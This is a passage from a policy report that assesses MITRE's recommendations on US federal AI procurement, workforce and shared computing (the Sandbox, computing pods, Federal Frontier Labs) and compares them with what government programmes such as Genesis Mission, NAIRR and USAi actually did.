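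The main objection is that these agreements can weaken competition and oversight. The regulation slows purchases, but it also sets rules for comparing offers and keeping records. In a 2021 audit, the Defense Department's Inspector General found that contracting staff had not properly tracked other transactions awarded through consortia (groups of companies that compete for projects under one agreement) or consistently followed the rules for awarding them. MITRE suggested consortia as one way to extend its approach beyond defence, but did not discuss this risk.

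Both arguments can be right, because a larger pool of companies helps only if the agency compares them. MITRE offered no data on whether other transactions produced better or cheaper AI. An agency using other transactions could reduce the risk by advertising each project, testing at least two prototypes and publishing its reasons for the final choice.

MITRE also wanted a government-wide version of Tradewinds, a Pentagon programme for buying AI and data tools. Companies submit short video pitches, and if a company passes a review, buyers can negotiate with it without running a new competition. MITRE said a purchase takes 30 to 90 days.

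Only Congress can grant other transaction authority, so OMB could not have extended it by memorandum. Congress has given versions of it to some civilian agencies, including NASA, although MITRE described it as specific to the Defense Department. The government has tried other ways to simplify civilian purchasing. Under its OneGov strategy, GSA negotiates software prices centrally so that each agency doesn't have to, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains.

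Another reform is closer to MITRE's advice. Cloud companies usually need security approval from a programme called FedRAMP before agencies can use their services. MITRE recommended sponsorship and support for smaller companies seeking approval. FedRAMP 20x, a newer version of the process, aims to remove the need for an agency sponsor.

#### Training, components and data

MITRE proposed a specialised AI certificate for contracting staff and project managers, like earlier federal programmes for cloud computing and cybersecurity. It also wanted GSA to collect examples of successful and failed AI purchases. OMB supports AI training in M-25-21 but does not require a certificate.

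MITRE also proposed a "bill of materials" for each AI system, listing its models, other components and training data. Software buyers already use such lists to check whether a product contains a faulty part. For AI, a list could also help an agency look for biased data or copyright problems. MITRE pointed to SPDX 3.0, a technical standard with formats for describing AI models and data sets.

OMB adopted part of this idea. In M-24-10, Young required agencies to document the sources of data used in AI that affects rights or safety. If they couldn't get the data itself, they had to get a sufficient description from the vendor. Some companies objected that full documentation was impractical and could expose trade secrets. OMB kept the requirement because flawed training data can harm a system's performance, but said detailed summaries could be enough. The purchasing advice in M-25-21 only encourages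 agencies to document data sources where practicable.

In December 2025, OMB added to that year's rules with M-26-04, which carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. The memo tells agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors of large language models, such as model or data cards, which briefly describe how a developer built and tested a system. MITRE had recommended such cards in 2024, citing an earlier OMB memo, M-24-10.

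On data rights, MITRE advised that the government should control the data it supplies and the results, while the vendor keeps its algorithm. A standard licence may be enough for a low-risk commercial product, but MITRE recommended negotiating each contract separately for complex or high-stakes systems, because more access to the vendor's technology usually costs more.

OMB takes a similar position in M-25-21, saying that agencies should keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements to it, such as cleaning and labelling. Vendors should not use the data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. OMB also advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too difficult or expensive.

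### How MITRE's emphasis changed

MITRE (2025) put far more weight on speed than in its earlier advice when it responded on 13 March 2025 to the White House's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. It called for "minimal, targeted rules" and presented AI assurance, its term for building justified confidence in a system, as a way to speed up adoption. Competition with China, which had played little part in the earlier advice on governance and purchasing, became a main argument.

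In April 2024, MITRE warned that OMB's minimum practices were "likely to also become maximum practices" unless OMB gave more direction. It asked for a detailed template for impact assessments and more guidance on auditing algorithms. Eleven months later, by contrast, it wanted "lean, practical processes with minimal federal footprint".

MITRE changed only part of its position between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it already thought OMB paid too little attention to the benefits of AI. By 2025 its call to protect cautious staff had become a call for legal protection for early adopters, and its staffing advice had moved from federal employees to the national workforce, with proposals for schools, factory workers and business leaders. It was also answering different questions. OMB had asked about rules for managing risk, whereas the 2025 request followed President Trump's order to remove barriers to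 American AI.

OMB issued its new memoranda three weeks after this response. In the announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia, a federal technology official, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". MITRE had also criticised "outdated procurement rules". But the complaint was common, and MITRE had addressed its response to a different White House office for a different document. The response also allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so any influence could be hard to trace.

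### Where agencies stood in 2026

Federal use of AI has grown quickly but is concentrated in a few agencies. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses reported by 41 agencies in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. Five agencies accounted for 52.5 per cent of the 2025 total: Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs are MITRE sponsors.

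| Agency size | Average uses reported, 2024 | Average uses reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 staff) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies' share of the total rose from 69 to 76 per cent in a year. These figures are approximate because agencies report their own uses, and some list ordinary statistical software. The count also leaves out the Defense Department. Clearer instructions probably explain part of the growth. Among uses whose status agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

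Agencies have also been slow to follow the rules that OMB did adopt. For more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025, agencies had not reported some of the required information about how they were managing risk. They may have done the work without reporting it, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

AI skills remain scarce. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just under 3 per cent mentioned AI. The share reached about 8 per cent in 2024, then the number of listings fell as hiring slowed across the government. Listings don't show how many people agencies hired, and some staff with AI skills work under other job titles. Agencies also depend heavily on contractors, which makes MITRE's third workforce group, the people who buy and manage AI, very important. Contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the fully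 deployed systems for which agencies reported whether contractors were involved.

The 2025 staff cuts probably made the shortage worse. At least a quarter of the AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of those hired were still on probation and easier to dismiss when the cuts began. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) puts the reduction in the federal workforce at about 250,000, but nobody has published a count of the AI specialists who left. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, also took over the US Digital Service, and the government closed 18F, another team of technologists.

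Brookings argues that the cuts also made the remaining staff more cautious. DOGE linked AI to a smaller workforce, which gave employees a reason to resist tools that might have helped them. DOGE's access to sensitive records may also have made agencies less willing to share data. Brookings based this account partly on 11 interviews at eight agencies, so it is unclear how widespread the reaction was. The administration has since created the US Tech Force to bring technologists into government for two-year terms, but agencies will still need permanent staff to maintain their systems after they leave.

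## MITRE's advice on computing power, and what government did

An agency needs computers to run its AI, as well as approval, trained staff and a supplier. MITRE first addressed the need for computers with the Sandbox, one machine for many agencies. In 2025, MITRE proposed a national network of such machines and a new kind of public-private laboratory to use them.

### The case for one shared machine

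Clancy told IT Brew in 2024 that without a common platform, every agency would buy its own supercomputer and spend "a couple years figuring out how to use it" before starting on applications. Sharing would spread the cost of the hardware and of the engineers who support it, and each agency would learn from a trial what to buy later. The government already owned many GPUs, but they were scattered, and Clancy told Nextgov/FCW that they were "not really accessible environments" for large AI jobs.

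Sharing saves the most money when each agency needs the machine only occasionally. Suppose five agencies each need a machine like Judy for ten weeks a year. Buying five would cost $100 million, and each would stand idle about four-fifths of the time. One shared machine would cost $20 million and could serve all five if they can wait their turn, but an agency responding to a cyberattack can't wait. A single large job can also hold up everyone else. The Weather 1K simulations, for example, took the equivalent of 58 days on the whole machine.

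Few agencies would have bought a supercomputer in any case. Most could rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company, an alternative that Clancy's comparison left out. The hardware cost of $1.84 per GPU-hour estimated earlier assumes that Judy runs around the clock for five years. The cost rises quickly if the machine is less busy or becomes outdated sooner:

| Share of time in use | Cost per GPU-hour over five years | Cost per GPU-hour over three years |
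|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $1.84 | $3.07 |
| 75 per cent | $2.45 | $4.09 |
| 50 per cent | $3.68 | $6.14 |
| 25 per cent | $7.36 | $12.27 |

Electricity for the servers would add about 13 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and staff would add more. An agency can compare the total with a quote from a cloud company approved to hold its data. If the quote were $4 an hour, Judy's hardware and electricity would cost less than the cloud if the machine were used half the time for five years, but more if it were used three-quarters of the time for three years. MITRE has not published how much the machine is used.

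The three-year column matters because newer chips soon do more work for the same electricity and floor space. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 and its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024, two months before MITRE announced the Sandbox. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the Energy Department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPS (4,000 exaFLOPS) of low-precision computing on about 230 megawatts. That is roughly 4,000 times Judy's advertised speed for about 730 times the power of Judy's servers. Part of the difference may come from measuring speed with numbers shorter than the 8-bit ones used for Judy, and some of the department's machines may not have been running yet.

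Clancy's argument also depends on agencies being able to put their data on a shared machine. The Sandbox is approved for data only up to CUI, which is enough for much civilian work but not for the classified projects of defence and intelligence agencies.

The argument for a trial before a purchase is stronger than the argument based on cost. An agency that has trained a model on Judy knows how many GPU-hours the job took, how much storage it needed and whether its records were good enough. That information is useful whichever supplier it chooses. But if MITRE's engineers prepared the data, the agency may still underestimate the staff it will need.

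### Computing pods

MITRE proposed shared computing on a much larger scale in March 2025, in its response on the AI Action Plan. Companies were building enormous data centres for commercial AI laboratories, through projects such as Stargate, and MITRE argued that government needed large-scale computing sooner than it could get it from them. It recommended "commercially packaged, self-contained, exascale AI-computing pods" that existing computing centres could install. It matched three types of pod to the sensitivity of the work:

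| Work | Proposed hosts |
|---|---|
| Open science | Energy Department national laboratories |
| Controlled unclassified | Defense Department service laboratories, FFRDCs and university-affiliated research centres |
| Classified | National security data centres |

MITRE expected working clusters within 12 months of authorisation. Its own experience suggests this is realistic for the hardware, since it announced the Sandbox in May 2024 and had Judy running by the end of the year. But it had to give up its first site for lack of electricity, and its approval to hold CUI seems to have come after the launch. A classified pod would also need a secure building and cleared staff. Congress could cause further delay by authorising the programme without funding it.

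MITRE did not specify the price or number of pods. If it used "exascale" in the same sense as when describing Judy, each pod would cost around $20 million at 2024 prices and have the same limits as Judy on what it could train.

### Federal Frontier Labs

The pods would supply computing power to Federal Frontier Labs, which MITRE proposed in the same response. MITRE (2025) described the labs more fully on 29 May, in comments on the government's plan for AI research. Each lab would be a partnership in which AI companies contribute models and expertise, agencies contribute data and knowledge of their missions, and universities contribute research. Vetted researchers from outside government could work with sensitive data under a new type of security clearance.

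The labs would have three kinds of work:

- **Adapting commercial models.** AI companies would keep developing general-purpose models, and the labs would extend them for federal missions.
- **Training specialised models.** The labs would use federal data to build foundation models for fields such as health care, defence and intelligence. Defence models might predict when equipment needs maintenance, and intelligence models might interpret images or intercepted signals.
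- **Researching new methods.** Universities would help study alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They would also work on small models for devices with little power, and on federated learning, which trains a model across several organisations without pooling their data.

MITRE gave two reasons why companies would not do enough of this on their own. Some government problems offer too little profit, and the government owns the data that would set a specialised model apart. It also argued, on strategic grounds, that any country can buy commercial AI products, but only the United States can train models on its own government's records.

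The point about data is more convincing than the one about profit. A company can't train on tax files or intelligence reports without an agency's permission. But the partnership MITRE cited as something the labs could build on, between Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI, shows that a leading company was already willing to work on government science. A company might still neglect a small benefits programme with no prestige and few potential customers.

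The proposal also depends on whether specialised models remain worth training. If a general-purpose model can answer an agency's questions well after reading the relevant records, the agency needs secure access to that model and may not need to train its own. The case for specialised training is stronger when the data look unlike anything a general model was trained on, as with radar signals or raw network logs. MITRE did not compare the two approaches or say who would own the finished models.

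Like the Sandbox, the labs combine government data, outside expertise and dedicated hardware, and aim at work with limited commercial appeal. MITRE drew the connection itself in May 2025, citing the Sandbox in a footnote as an example of a secure place to work with government data.

### MITRE's stake in the advice

MITRE, which runs six FFRDCs, advised the government to put computing pods in such centers. In May it also suggested that FFRDCs could act as "catalysts" for national research challenges in fields such as biotechnology, energy and cybersecurity. If the government accepted this advice, MITRE could receive new machines, new projects and more money from sponsors.

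MITRE addressed this kind of concern at the start of its March response. It has no owners or shareholders, does not sell products and does not compete with industry, which it said allows its work to be "truly objective and data-driven". This rules out some motives, since nobody at MITRE would collect a dividend from a new pod and the company would not be steering agencies towards its own software. It also recommended hosts it does not run, including the Energy Department's laboratories, most of which are FFRDCs under other operators.

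But a non-profit can still want to grow, and new machines would bring staff and influence to MITRE and work to its existing centres. The rule against competing with industry doesn't ensure impartial advice either, because the main alternative to a pod at an FFRDC is often a commercial cloud. In those cases, when MITRE recommends the pod, it is advising the government to choose an FFRDC over a company.

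None of this shows that the advice was wrong, and MITRE did not hide its position, since it describes its FFRDCs on the first page of the response. But the evidence is incomplete, because MITRE published no cost comparison between a pod and rented computing, and no criteria for choosing among hosts. A government that liked the idea could have another body compare the costs and let institutions compete to host the machines.

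### What government did

By December 2026 the government had expanded several ways to get computing power or AI models. These serve different users than the Sandbox does, although some agencies could use more than one.

| Programme | Who may use it | For what | Main difference from the Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | US researchers, educators and students | Research and teaching | Serves the academic community |
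| Genesis Mission | The Energy Department and its partners | Science, energy and national security | Much larger, and centred on national laboratories |
| USAi | All federal agencies | Trying and using commercial models | Offers finished models |
| OneGov discounts | Federal agencies | Buying commercial models | Lowers prices but provides no shared facility |

#### The AI Action Plan and classified computing

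The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after MITRE's response. It expected agencies to use AI with some of their most sensitive data, and wanted data centres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted in Mahmood 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). It assigned the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help write technical standards for these data centres. By early 2026 the Pentagon was drafting such standards.

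This part of the plan overlaps with MITRE's proposal for classified pods, but a standard does not supply chips. Mahmood argues in a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, that classified computing "barely exists today". The brief's most striking example is US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The command ran short of classified computing in 2025 and obtained 28 H100s, about a ninth as many as Judy has. Its chief data officer knew of no other part of the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks.

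One official may not know of every classified GPU, and intelligence agencies don't publish how many they have. Mahmood is also arguing for more spending. Even so, a major command's need for 28 chips suggests the shortage was serious.

Mahmood recommends building secure data centres with large cloud companies, in perhaps 18 months. They would have the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, about 400 times Judy's total. The proposal is modelled on Solstice, a data centre of that size that the Energy Department was planning with NVIDIA and Oracle. MITRE had proposed installing smaller machines at existing centres, which would be quicker but would support fewer users.

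#### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing, data and models that their universities may not be able to afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners.

In September 2026 NSF moved to make the programme permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will run a single online portal, train users and coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply the resources.

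The award therefore pays mainly for coordination. A professor studying fraud detection could apply for computing time, but a benefits office that wanted to train a model on its own claims data would have to get computing time elsewhere, such as from the Sandbox.

#### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest the government has come to MITRE's Federal Frontier Labs. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department is building a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory instruments, AI systems and scientific data.

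Trump's order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific challenge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The department also had 120 days to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies. GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies were taking part by July 2026, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security, both MITRE sponsors.

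The scale of companies' involvement in the Genesis Mission weakens MITRE's claim about commercial interest. Eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from NVIDIA and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). They are mostly pledging their own products, which may cost them less than $2.4 billion to provide and could win them future customers. The department also required large teams applying for a $293 million funding programme to include an industry partner.

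The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The number of projects doesn't show whether science has become more productive, which will take longer to judge. Darío Gil, the official in charge, has rejected reports that his office is diverting funds from other research to Genesis.

Genesis has far more computing power than the Sandbox, but its projects concern science, energy and national security. A project to search an agency's own regulations or sort benefit claims would fit better in the Sandbox. Weather and cybersecurity models could fit in either.

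#### USAi and discounted models

GSA, the central purchasing agency, launched USAi in August 2025 so that any federal agency could try commercial AI models before buying them. It included tools for chat, writing code and summarising documents. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) calls such trials "a central pillar" of the AI Action Plan, although GSA had its own product to promote. MeriTalk (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026.

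GSA justifies USAi much as Clancy justified the Sandbox. Ryan Palmer, GSA's AI architecture lead, described agencies "solving the same problems over and over and over again" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). GSA handles purchasing and testing centrally, which can save each agency months of security approval.

Palmer also pointed out that AI advances so quickly that a long trial can be out of date by the time it ends. The Sandbox has this problem too, because an agency that spends a year preparing data and training a model may find that a newer commercial model already does the job.

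USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of use, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Unlike the Sandbox, USAi does not require a contract with MITRE, but it is meant for using and comparing existing models. An agency that wants to train a new model from its own satellite images or network logs needs GPUs and engineers.

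GSA's OneGov price deals also cover models that agencies buy directly. OpenAI offers agencies a 50 per cent discount with no minimum spend (McGreevy and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence*). The deal runs through 2028 and charges by use, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Anthropic agreed in October to a 40 per cent discount on use of its Claude models, also with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

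Those terms make a small trial cheap. An agency whose security rules allow it could test a commercial model on a few hundred of its own documents, then apply for time on Judy only if the results fall short.
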